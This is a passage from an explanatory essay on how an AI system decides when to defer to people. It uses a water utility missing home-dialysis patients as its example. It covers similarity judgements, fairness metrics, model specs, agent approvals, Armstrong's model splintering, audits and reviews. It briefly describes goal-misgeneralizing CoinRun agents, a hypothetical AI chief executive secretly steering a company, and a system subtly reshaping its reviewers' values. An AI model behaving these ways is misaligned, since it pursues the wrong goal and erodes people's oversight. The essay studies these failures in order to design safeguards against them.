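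But the second list has two Nordic countries, which split the votes of people who think a Nordic country is most like Austria, so Sweden would lose votes even if nobody's view of it had changed. Sweden and Norway together get 40% in that list, not far below Sweden's 49% in the first. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, call this a substitution effect. They repeated Tversky's experiments and found an average shift of 4.75% in the direction he predicted. When they prevented substitution, their combined data showed no sign of a remaining effect. One way to prevent it is to have people rank all the options instead of choosing one, and a designer collecting judgements for a deferral system could do the same.

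So people's judgements are more stable than Tversky's most famous examples suggest, although careless questions can distort them. Better wording still cannot remove the effect of purpose, as in Goodman's luggage example, because the purpose is part of what people are judging.

### Training a system on human judgements

Engineers have used such judgements to change how AI systems represent images. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, start from a common task in which people see three images and pick the odd one out. Their method, AligNet, has three steps:

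1. Adjust one vision model until its choices resemble those in an existing collection of human judgements.
2. Have this "teacher" model judge a very large number of new triplets, which would be too expensive to put to people.
3. Train other vision models to reproduce the teacher's judgements.

The researchers collected new human judgements at three levels of detail to test the results at each one. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

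| What the triplet tests | Models' match with people before training | After training | How often people agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| The boundary between categories | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The trained models can exceed the figures in the last column because the researchers compared them with the majority's choice, and individuals often choose differently. The largest gains were at the coarsest level. For instance, one model placed lizards near plants of similar colour and texture before training, and near other animals afterwards.

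The second row matters most for deferral, because the 401st reduction differs from its precedents within a category. Training helped less with such distinctions, and people agreed on them only two-thirds of the time. A system that learned the majority's view of them would overrule a large minority whenever it classed a case as familiar.

The trained models offer a partial remedy. People take longer over triplets they find hard, and after training the models' uncertainty tracked people's response times much more closely than before. At the coarsest level the correlation was about 0.5, compared with at most 0.18 for the original models. A deferral system could use this uncertainty to decide when to ask. That wouldn't help with the dialysis case, though, because an engineer who sees only "pressure reduction, 2 a.m., cast-iron pipe" has no reason to be uncertain.

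More recent work lets the measure change with context. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, used judgements that people made while viewing an additional image. In one example, the three images to compare show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with a fixed measure groups the two vehicles and treats the dog as the odd one out. People who also saw a picture of a deer chose the canoe instead, because the deer drew their attention to animals.

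The researchers trained a small network that uses the context image to stretch or shrink the directions along which the model compares the other images. The network improved predictions of people's choices by up to 15% over a model without context, and it helped even for models already trained with AligNet. The result supports Goodman's point about luggage and suggests that a system can learn how similarity shifts with circumstances. But the researchers supplied the context. The water system would need a way to identify medical need as the relevant context for the 401st reduction, and its records have no field that provides this information.

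Designers could instead use an existing embedding model, which turns words or images into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, tested 12 widely used models and found that they only partly matched people's judgments of similarity. In theLGB study, 115 people saw two pairs of items at a time and chose the more similar pair, making 2,875 choices in total. Models built for text alone did better overall than those that handle both text and images. The words were drawn at random from a vocabulary list, so the test doesn't show how well the models would compare two entries in a water company's log.

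### Whether human similarity carries human values

These experiments measure whether a system groups things as people do. To decide when to defer, a system needs to separate situations where people would want different actions, and tests on photographs of dogs and canoes provide little evidence of whether it can.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested the connection directly. They wrote 50 short descriptions of morally relevant actions, such as picking up illegal items at a post office, and collected human ratings of how moral each action was and human judgments of how similar the actions were to each other. They then took similarity scores for the same actions from a range of language models and gave each set of scores to a simple learning agent. The agent chose actions from half the list, received the human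 morality rating as its reward, and used the similarity scores to guess the ratings of actions it hadn't tried. It then had to choose among the other 25 actions without further feedback.

Agents whose similarity scores were closer to people's took fewer immoral actions while learning and chose better among the new actions. The researchers found a similar pattern for most of ten values, including honesty and fairness. In a control test, they rewarded the agent for the length of a description in characters, and people's similarity scores were not the best guide to that length.

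This is evidence that people's ordinary judgements of similarity contain some information about what they value. It also supports the distinction between relevance and verdict, since the similarity scores didn't include the ratings, which the agent had to learn separately. A company could therefore ask people which districts are alike without asking anyone to decide in advance what to do in each.

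Two of their other results are less encouraging. In simulations where the researchers corrupted the similarity scores by varying amounts, an agent with sufficiently bad scores did worse than one that used no similarity scores. They also showed, mathematically and with the language models, that errors in the similarity scores between old and new actions do more damage than errors in the scores among old actions. A deferral system depends on similarities between old and new cases, which people can't have judged for a case nobody has seen.

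The problem in the experiment was also easier than the water system's. Every description mentioned whatever made the action right or wrong, whereas "reduce pressure in district 14" doesn't mention dialysis. The raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the researchers warn that the ratings don't represent everyone's values.

### Laying down the measure

Instead of inferring a measure from many small judgements, people could decide on one openly. Computer scientists who study fairness have proposed this for decisions about individuals. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define a system as individually fair if it treats similar people similarly. For any two people x and y,

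D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the set of probabilities that the system assigns to the possible outcomes for x, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. The distance d(x, y) measures how different people x and y are for the task. If two loan applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of getting the loan may differ by at most five percentage points.

This inequality has nearly the same form as local generalization, in which the loss from copying a decision is at most a constant times the distance. But local generalization is a claim about the world that facts can prove false, while individual fairness is a requirement on the system, so no fact about the applicants can show that d is wrong. A bank that set large distances between applicants of different races could satisfy the inequality and still discriminate freely.

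Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that the inequality can't define fairness, because someone has to make moral judgements before there is a metric to use. To decide whether an applicant with good grades from a bad school is similar to one with better grades from a good school, we first need a view about what applicants deserve credit for. He adds that similar treatment isn't enough for fairness. In the water example, a company that cut off every home would still treat similar homes similarly. He also worries that metrics learned from people will contain their implicit biases, and that for many tasks no single number can combine values that have no common scale.

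"Fairness Through Awareness" suggests that a regulator might impose the metric or a civil rights organization propose it, and says it should be public and open to revision. This is a good reply if the aim is to use the inequality rather than to define fairness with it. Critics can point to specific faults in a published metric, which they can't do when a bank's staff compare applicants in their heads. Fleisher himself accepts individual fairness as one tool among several.

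Other replies try to reduce what people have to specify. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) builds an approximate metric mainly from an arbiter's comparisons, such as whether one person is more like a second or a third, and needs only a few numerical answers. The method assumes that the arbiter has no explicit bias and knows the field well. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) requires even less from people. Its auditor recognizes unfair treatment on seeing it but never describes a metric, and the system learns from the auditor's objections.

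That approach suits loans better than dialysis, because a bank can reverse an unfair refusal, whereas an auditor who objects after the pressure has dropped is too late to protect the patient. The water company could show the auditor proposed decisions before acting on them, but it would then be deferring on every decision until the system had learned enough.

Fleisher's objection is weaker against a deferral system than against a definition of fairness, because the metric needs moral input but doesn't determine what to do. A company can declare that homes with medical equipment are far from homes without it and leave open whose supply to reduce in a drought. His point about values without a common scale is harder to answer. If a district differs from its precedents a little in medical need and a lot in consent, a single distance has to weigh one difference against the other. A designer can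 avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each respect and having the system defer when a case crosses any of them, although each added threshold brings more questions.

### Written rules

AI companies mostly give their models written guidance instead of metrics. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally favours good judgement over strict rules. For long autonomous tasks, it says that waiting for a human can take a long time and encourages the model to find ways to keep working in the meantime. It calls for special caution before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. OpenAI's September 2025 Model Spec tells a model to act within an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop for clarification or approval.

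Both passages rely more on stakes and permission than on novelty. This avoids the question of how different a situation must be to count as new, but raises a similar one about which actions are destructive or out of scope. A model that classifies the 401st reduction as routine maintenance won't treat it as destructive, and the reduction would fall within any scope that allowed pressure reductions.

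Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, looked for places where model specifications leave a decision open. They started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, much more fine-grained than the principles in a typical specification. They then generated more than 300,000 requests in which two values conflict and gave them to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. One request asked whether an internet provider should charge poor rural communities less than rich cities. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 emphasized profit.

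The researchers scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposed to a value) to 6 (strongly in favour). The scores of at least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 requests. On more than 70,000, the gap was much wider, with some answers favouring the value and others opposing it.

These figures don't measure how often written principles fail in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to cause conflict. The companies also write different guidance, so their models may disagree even if each document is clear. The researchers got better evidence by checking five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. All five broke it 5 to 13 times as often on requests where the models disagreed most. Often a model would struggle to satisfy two principles at once, such as assuming good intentions and avoiding harm.

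Even deciding whether an answer complied was difficult. Three AI models judged the answers, and their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One judge approved an answer because the specification lets a model push back like a conscientious employee. Another rejected the same answer because the user had only asked the model to transform a text, which the specification allows. Both judges applied real rules, but they described the request differently, much as the justices in *Michael H.* did with fatherhood.

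The researchers acknowledge that their study has limits. The values came from Claude's conversations, Claude models did most of the scoring, and training data could explain some of the differences. Newer models may also behave differently. But clearer drafting alone probably won't remove the problem, since the researchers think even the most careful specification can't anticipate every case.

A model may also group principles differently from the people who read them. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate copies of several open models on one value at a time, for 49 of the values. They then measured how the training changed each model's behaviour on the other values. Similarity between the values' descriptions, as scored by a sentence-embedding model, barely predicted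 these changes (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the patterns inside a model when it followed or violated each value predicted them better (0.45). The wording alone of a rule such as "be careful with medical equipment" is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will generalize it to neighbouring rules, as its writer may expect.

### Approvals

People also choose a level of abstraction when they approve an action. Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, commonly ask before running a command. Users of Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, can approve a single command or write a rule that covers every command beginning with the same words.

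Suppose an agent asks to run "git push", which uploads a programmer's changes to a copy of the project shared with colleagues. A forced push starts with the same words but can overwrite the colleagues' work.

| What the user approves | The same upload tomorrow | A forced push | Deleting a folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| This command, once | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Every command that begins with "git push" | Act | Act | Ask |
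| Every command | Act | Act | Act |

The middle rule's categories depend on how a command is spelled. If the user added a rule blocking the word "--force", it would catch most forced pushes but miss one written with a plus sign in front of the branch name, which has the same effect. To categorize commands correctly, the rule would have to refer to the consequence, such as overwriting someone else's work, and the agent would have to recognize when a command has that consequence.

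Approving every command individually is safer only while the user reads the requests. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. This could mean that people tire of approving narrow categories of action and choose the broadest one available. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them were probably watching the agent instead of approving its actions in advance.

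The same study found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This suggests that a model will ask without a fixed rule, but the number of questions doesn't measure whether it asked about the right things. For example, an agent could ask which of two file names the user prefers and then overwrite a colleague's work without asking.

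### Relying on what people report

If people set the categories, the circularity argument against the system is much weaker. Using a level of abstraction that people provided requires assuming only that their reports are a reasonable guide to what they care about. On this reading, the system relies on a procedure, and people still have real decisions to make.

However, the system inherits any faults in people's reports. A designer can manage some of these by asking the same question in several wordings to see whether the framing changes the answer, and by making the system defer on cases where people disagree about what is similar. Omissions are much harder to deal with, because a feature that nobody mentions produces no disagreement.

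Asking more people helps if they don't all overlook the same things. Suppose each person independently has a 5% chance of thinking of home dialysis. A panel of ten will miss it about 60% of the time, and a panel of fifty about 8%. But if each person also has a 5% chance of insisting on an irrelevant distinction, such as pipe colour, and the company adopts every suggestion, the panel of fifty will add that distinction 92% of the time. A larger panel improves the categories only if people are more likely to think of features that matter than of features that don't, or if someone reviews the list.

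The independence assumption is also doubtful. Fifty water engineers have similar training and have read the same incident reports, so if one overlooks dialysis, the others probably will too. A kidney nurse would mention it almost at once. But the company has to choose whom to ask before it knows what they will say, and it is more likely to invite the nurse if it already suspects that some customers depend on the water supply to stay alive. That suspicion is also a judgement about what matters, though a much vaguer one than a list of features. Even the nurse can name only the treatments that exist when the company asks.

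## What to do when the categories stop fitting the world

Suppose the company consulted the kidney nurse when dialysis took place only in hospitals. She told the engineers to watch for hospitals, so they added a hospital field to the system, kept the pressure up in areas that had one and approved cuts elsewhere. The field worked well for years because everyone whose life depended on the flow was in a hospital. Then manufacturers built dialysis machines small enough to use at home. The field still recorded hospitals correctly, but it no longer showed every place where a cut could kill someone.

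A description that was right when people chose it can fail because features that used to occur together no longer do, or because something appears that the description can't express. Which of these happens depends partly on the description. If a system records both hospitals and dialysis patients, the first patient to have dialysis at home shows up as a new combination of familiar values, but if it records only hospitals, nothing in its records changes.

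*Learning Theory*, a page from the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists a shift in inputs as one reason a model that does well in training may act unsafely elsewhere. Stuart Armstrong thinks most problems in AI safety are versions of this problem, though he adds that a theory that everything fits into deserves some suspicion.

### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong says that a model splinters when the features or concepts on which someone built a goal break down. He and his colleague Rebecca Gorman distinguish four terms:

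- **Model splintering** is the breakdown of features and concepts in the move from one model of the world to another. In the example, "hospital" stops marking the places where people depend on the flow.
- **Value splintering** is what then happens to a goal or reward that relies on those features. "Never cut off a hospital" no longer protects everyone it was meant to protect.
- **Concept extrapolation** means extending a concept to the new model, for instance by working out what should now count as a place of medical care.
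- **Value extrapolation** is concept extrapolation applied to a value, a goal or a reward.

A concept can have one obvious successor or several. Armstrong gives the example of temperature in the everyday sense of "it's hot today", which has at least two. Physicists define temperature by how energy changes with entropy, while neuroscientists study the sensation of heat or cold.

His fullest example is a company run by an AI. Its designers train it to raise the share price, using examples of good and bad decisions by human chief executives. The AI switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, which serve as assistants and companions. It hands out prototypes at the annual shareholders' meeting. The public reacts badly, the government bans further production, and the company closes for good. But the AI had planned all of this from the start,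 leaving the shareholders with the only bears in existence. The bears bring them prestige, listen sympathetically and manage their social media accounts so well that the shareholders become more popular.

Share price and benefit to shareholders went together in training, but they splinter here, because the price is zero and the shareholders have arguably gained. This is unexpected but not a moral surprise, since someone could estimate what the bears are worth and compare it with the lost shares. The morality of making the bears also splinters, and it is harder to settle because few people have ever thought about it. Armstrong says he would want to know more about whether the bears suffer and what they prefer, and that he could decide either way.

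An AI that defers to people can ask for their view if they have one that the training data expressed in too little detail. But if their view is itself undefined, asking produces only a first reaction, which may depend on how they were asked. They also need time and information to form a view.

### A test for splintering

Armstrong has also formalized these ideas. A model M consists of a set of features F, a set of environments E in which the model is supposed to hold, and a probability distribution Q that predicts some facts from others. A second model M\* refines M if it covers at least the same environments and is better by some standard, such as accuracy. A map q takes each environment that M\* shares with M to its description in M.

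Now take a reward R that uses only the old features. A refactoring of R is a reward R\* on the new features that gives the same answers wherever the old model applied:

R\*(e\*) = R(q(e\*))

In the water example, the old model has one feature, "hospital", and R imposes a penalty of 1 for cutting the pressure where there is a hospital. The refined model adds "dialysis patient". Two refactorings are possible.

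| District | Occurred in training? | Penalty if hospitals matter | Penalty if dialysis patients matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital with dialysis patients | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Dialysis patient at home, no hospital | No | 0 | 1 |
| Hospital without dialysis patients | No | 1 | 0 |

The refactorings agree on every case in training but disagree on the last two rows, so the reward has splintered. Armstrong proposes that the system ask for feedback or act conservatively, choosing an action that does well under both rewards. Until the engineers answer, the system would maintain pressure in the last two districts.

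This identifies the problem more precisely than a test for novelty, because a new feature splinters a reward only when there is more than one way to extend the reward. But the definition allows far too many extensions. If no valve stuck during training, a reward that matches R everywhere except in districts with a sticking valve is also a refactoring. Armstrong compares this problem to grue and restricts the test to "natural" refactorings, which are simple and differ from each other by more than some tolerance. He concedes that simplicity depends on the features available. The simplest extension for a model that records temperature can differ from the simplest for one that records how far the temperature is from normal. So someone also has to choose the features and the tolerance.

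One reader pointed out that the natural extension can be the wrong one. Armstrong's running example is a factory that sorts two kinds of object, and the reader imagined a manager who keeps one of each in a display case for visitors. A good sorting robot should leave those two alone, but a preference for simplicity rules out arbitrary exceptions like this.

The test works best on features that varied together in training. It does much worse on features that never varied, such as home dialysis in the original 400 reductions, because the simplest extension of the engineers' approvals doesn't depend on them. Armstrong proposes adding a term, log Q(e), that penalizes environments whose features were improbable in training, but he says this is almost certainly too restrictive to be useful. If the date is a feature, for instance, every day after training is abnormal. The designers would have to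 exempt the features that may change freely, such as the date. Choosing the exemptions again requires judging which differences matter, but changes in any feature the designers overlook are still penalized.

Splintering can also escape notice if it happens in stages. Suppose the system first encounters hospitals without dialysis patients while it still records only hospitals. The one natural way to extend its reward is to protect hospitals. When the company later adds a field for dialysis, the reward already concerns hospitals alone, so nothing seems to splinter. If the system had compared the final model directly with its training districts, where hospitals and dialysis patients always went together, it would have found two ways to extend the reward. Armstrong therefore wants the system to compare each new model with the original training environment instead of the latest update.

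### Finding out which features come apart

In the interview, Armstrong describes an experiment on pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other. The labelled pictures show either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also separate the zeros from the ones, so there are hundreds of candidate features. Unlabelled pictures narrow them down. If many of these show a zero above a one, the features that no longer match are the top and bottom digits. If they show digits whose left and right halves don't match, the mismatch is between other features.

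This is useful for deferral because the unlabelled pictures contain no information about anyone's values. A water company could give its system data on households that no engineer has ruled on, and the system could detect that hospitals and dialysis no longer go together. The data would still need to contain some trace of dialysis. When a similar benchmark used smiling or sad faces with "happy" or "sad" written on them, Armstrong acknowledged that treating the expression and the text as the only two candidates was a human judgement about which features are important.

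Researchers have also tested this on CoinRun, the video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand wall during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the coin could be anywhere, agents trained this way often ran past it to the end of the level, even though the only reward was 10 points for the coin. This happened less often when the researchers moved the coin more often in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level. In a game this simple, then, the training data had to separate the coin from the wall only slightly. A company could try something similar by asking its engineers to rule on invented districts in which features that usually occur together do not, though it would have to think of the features first.

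*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports that ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), an agent developed by Armstrong's own company, Aligned AI, solves the original problem. The paper presents this as evidence that an agent can extend an underdefined goal correctly to new situations. It also describes CoinRun as a simplified example. CoinRun has only two plausible goals, reaching the coin and reaching the wall, while a city's water supply has many more.

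Older work in machine learning uses disagreement between candidate rules to decide when to ask. *Activized Learning* (2011) credits the standard algorithm to Cohn, Atlas and Ladner. The algorithm keeps every candidate rule that fits all the answers so far. It asks if two of these rules disagree about a new case, and otherwise it acts. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) notes that if the right rule is among the candidates, the algorithm gets every case right, including those it never asked about.

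This can greatly reduce the number of questions the system asks. Suppose the engineers approve any drop in flow below a fixed level and refuse any above it, and the system only has to find that level. It asks about a new case only if the drop lies between the largest they have approved and the smallest they have refused. If the cases arrive in random order, the chance that it asks about the nth case is at most 2/n, so it asks no more than about 19 questions on average in its first 10,000 cases. It also needs no distance or familiarity threshold. But if no candidate rule accounts for dialysis, all the rules give the same answer for the 401st reduction, and the system cuts the pressure without asking.

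### Armstrong's latest proposal and its critics

*Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) proposes a research programme, possibly run as a company, to build systems that extend human values to situations nobody has met. Such a system must recognize when it has left familiar territory in a way that matters to values, work out which features bear on the decision, and then reach a good decision and improve it with outside feedback. Armstrong stresses that systems leave familiar territory all the time, so the hard part is telling when it matters.

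He also argues that values are harder to extend than factual concepts. Scientists could refine "heat" and discard vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special force, because experiments showed which concepts worked. A system whose goal is to "avoid human suffering" can't discard "suffering", and it can't learn from observation how to extend the word to a new kind of mind. If this is right, it supports premise 3 of the circularity argument.

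The programme is mostly a plan so far. When a reader asked what the research would involve, Armstrong said he would not share all the details, which makes the method hard for outsiders to judge. Another reader argued that because language models learn from human writing, they already extend values about as far as people do and become uncertain where people would. Armstrong replied that a system may know what people would want without acting on it.

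Armstrong supports his view that current models lack this skill with a small test on a Claude model. Plato supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described the chicken only as a small, pale, rather stupid "fellow" of the listeners, held by the neck. The model recognized the story but still argued that the creature was human, and never asked whether it might be a chicken. This is one deliberately misleading prompt, as Armstrong admits, and people might fail it too. But it illustrates a danger for deferral, because the model reasoned competently from the description without questioning it.

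Earlier readers had objected more generally. One thought measures of uncertainty were useful for preventing many kinds of failure, but warned against expecting them to detect every bad situation in advance. Armstrong replied that detection is a matter of degree. A company that relies on such a detector should therefore have another safeguard that works when the detector fails.

### Using several grains at once

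A designer who can't decide between fine and coarse categories might use both. This achieves less than it seems to when the categories are nested, so that each coarse category is made up of whole finer ones. Suppose the log contains a single entry, a night-time pressure reduction in a district with iron pipes.

| New case | By action, time and pipe | By action and time | By action only |
|---|---|---|---|
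| Reduction, night, iron | Familiar | Familiar | Familiar |
| Reduction, night, plastic | New | Familiar | Familiar |
| Reduction, day, plastic | New | New | Familiar |
| Pressure increase, day, plastic | New | New | New |

A designer who combines the three grains by vote is indirectly choosing one of them. Each coarse category contains the finer ones, so a case that matches a precedent at a fine grain also matches it at every coarser grain, and a case that is new at a coarse grain is new at every finer one. Deferring when a case is new at any grain therefore gives the same results as using the finest grain alone. Deferring only when it is new at every grain gives the same results as using the coarsest, and a majority vote gives the same results as using the middle one.

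Nested grains are still useful if the system can respond in more than two ways. If a case is new only at the finest grain, the system could list it in a weekly report. If the case is also new at the middle grain, the system could notify an engineer, and if it is new at all three, it could wait for approval. But if the coarser descriptions left out dialysis, the 401st reduction would at most be listed in the weekly report.

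Categories that aren't nested are more promising. For example, a system could describe each situation with 20 yes-or-no features and defer whenever it encounters a new value for any one feature or a new combination of values for any pair.

| What has to be new | Maximum number of deferrals |
|---|---|
| The value of one feature | 21 |
| The values of a pair of features | 571 |
| The values of three features together | 7,981 |
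| The values of all 20 together | 1,048,576 |

There are 190 pairs of features, each with four possible combinations. The first case covers one combination for every pair, which leaves 570. Each later deferral uses up at least one of these, so the system would ask an engineer at most 571 questions over its life, fewer than the number of decisions it makes in one day at 1,000 a day. Deferring on new pairs would send the first case of dialysis at night to an engineer even if the system had already seen dialysis by day and other cuts at night.

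The rule misses dangers that arise only when three features combine. When the pairs are all familiar but come from cases that the engineers decided differently, it also doesn't specify which precedent to follow, so a cautious designer would make the system defer then too. The rule still compares only the features on the list.

### Asking people about the grain

If the list might be incomplete, the system could also ask people about that. It might say that it has been treating all pressure reductions alike and ask whether it should distinguish some of them. An answer about which distinctions to draw applies more widely than an answer about one case, because "yes, watch for home medical equipment" covers every district from then on. It is still difficult to decide when to ask.

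1. The system defers when a case is new under its description.
2. The description may omit something, so the designers add a rule that the system should ask about the description whenever it is in doubt.
3. To follow this rule, the system has to tell situations that cast doubt on the description from situations that don't, which requires a second description.
4. The second description may omit something too, so the designers need another rule for when to doubt that one, and so on.

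The second description raises the original question of how abstract to be, since the system would ask constantly if the description were too fine and never if it were too coarse. A description between these extremes might include "unusual pattern of household flow" and catch the dialysis machine, but only because someone had thought of household flow.

The disagreement method has the same problem. It replaces the second description with a set of candidate rules. If the set includes every possible rule, the system asks about everything, as a system neutral between all values would. With a smaller set, the system stops asking where the rules agree, whether or not they are right. Armstrong's test for splintering also depends on what counts as a natural extension.

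A more intelligent system might work out when people would want it to ask. One of Armstrong's readers considered this for an AI whose concepts are too complicated to show to anyone. The designers could make the AI want to find out what the person wants, and let it work out how to frame the question. But the reader pointed out that this would no longer work as a safety feature for that part of the AI's motivation, because it depends on the motivation already being right.

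Questions about the grain are still useful despite this regress, because each extra level may catch omissions that the level below missed, and one answer can prevent many mistakes. But the regress means that some questions have to start without the system detecting that anything is wrong.

### Reviewing the categories on a schedule

Engineers can review the categories on a fixed schedule, such as every January. The review then takes place whether or not the system has detected anything, which ends the regress because nobody needs to describe the situations that call for a review.

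With scheduled reviews, harm can continue until the next review. Suppose home dialysis begins at a random time of year and from then on the system cuts off patients 100 times a year. By the next review, it will have done so 50 times on average if reviews are annual, about 12 times if they are quarterly and about four times if they are monthly. The company has to decide how many cutoffs it could accept, and if they cause deaths, it may decide that no interval is short enough. A schedule suits harms that people can put right, or that become serious only after many repetitions.

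Reviewers also need information from outside the system's log, such as hospital admissions, visits to the districts or another conversation with the nurse. The log alone will show them thousands of routine reductions, and it has no field for dialysis. They should also compare the present with conditions when the categories were first chosen, and not just with last year's, because small changes can each look harmless and still add up.

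When they do add a feature, the system has to ask again. If it had 265 categories and the new feature can divide each of them, it may have to ask up to 265 more questions. The company can safely use an old precedent only on the side of the division where it can show the precedent belongs, which may require finding out who lived in a district ten years ago.

### Auditing decisions at random

Random audits don't require the system to recognize anything either. The company picks a fixed share of decisions at random and has someone examine them. If it audits 1% of decisions and a particular kind of case occurs 100 times, the auditor has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

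| Times the kind of case occurs | Auditing 0.1% | Auditing 1% | Auditing 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The audit figures are the same for dialysis patients, sticking valves and things nobody has named. At 1,000 decisions a day, a 1% audit takes ten examinations, however many features might matter. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues already asks its mentor at random moments to train the default policy, and a company could have the mentor look for missing features at the same time.

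With a 1% audit, an average of 99 harmful cases go unexamined before the auditor sees one. The audit protects the patient in that case only if it happens before the system carries out the decision. Otherwise, that patient has lost their water too. If the auditor checks ten decisions a day for a year and finds no problem in any of the 3,650, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 300 of that year's 365,000 decisions were of the harmful kind.

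This assumes that the auditor recognizes the problem. If an auditor notices a dialysis patient one time in five, a 1% audit works like a 0.2% audit, and the chance of catching at least one of 100 cases falls from 63% to 18%. If the auditor sees only "pressure reduction, 2 a.m., cast-iron pipe", the chance is zero, and more audits won't raise it. An engineer who audits ten decisions a day has time to telephone the district or look up who lives there, but couldn't do that for 1,000 decisions. Auditing therefore lets a company spend far more effort on each case it reviews than it could if every case were deferred.

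The lottery uses no measure of similarity, but it does need a list of decisions to draw from. If the system adjusts a valve 360 times during one reduction, someone has to say whether that is one decision or 360. If the system fails to raise the pressure when it should, the log may contain no decision, and the lottery cannot select that failure. Sampling moments in time and checking what the system was doing or failing to do in each district would cover these omissions. A company could also audit high-stakes decisions more often, as long as every other decision keeps some chance of selection. Without that minimum, the company's judgment of what is high-stakes would again determine which decisions anyone can review.

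### When the reviewers' values have changed

Reviews and audits both rely on future people's judgement. Suppose that in forty years the reviewers regard water pressure as a purely technical matter and remove "consent" from the list of features. The system then stops deferring on districts where nobody consulted the residents. If deferral was meant to protect the values of the system's builders, the review has changed what deferral protects.

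One reply is that deferral is meant to let people alive at the time decide questions the trainers didn't face, and their views may be better than the trainers'. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong cites the statement that all men are created equal, which eventually led to votes for women. That contradicts what its authors intended, yet he considers it a successful extension of a moral idea. Elsewhere he imagines a Victorian computer instructed to "protect women". Middle-class women in England at the time ran the household and couldn't vote, and wives couldn't own property. A system that kept its builders' categories might have preserved those conditions as part of protecting women.

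This reply is convincing when people change their minds through argument and experience, but much weaker when the system brought about the change. If the system seldom asks about consent, residents may get used to not being consulted and stop complaining, and reviewers may then conclude that consent doesn't matter. Forbidding the system to manipulate people would not be enough to prevent this. Armstrong argues that we will face circumstances in which we have no criteria for what counts as pressure or trickery, so an AI that avoids only what people now call manipulation could still influence them in ways nobody has classified.

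If a feature is added by mistake, people will notice the unnecessary questions. A mistaken removal is harder to discover because it ends the questions that would have shown that the feature mattered. A company could therefore let any reviewer add a feature but require wide agreement, over several reviews, to remove one. The list would tend to grow, which would be unworkable if the system compared full combinations, but under the rule for pairs, a 21st feature adds at most 60 questions.

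The company could also keep the old description running alongside the new one and show reviewers the cases where only the old one would have deferred. In forty years, a reviewer would see a cut in a district where nobody had asked the residents, with a note that the system would once have stopped to ask. She might decide that the old concern was outdated or call the residents.
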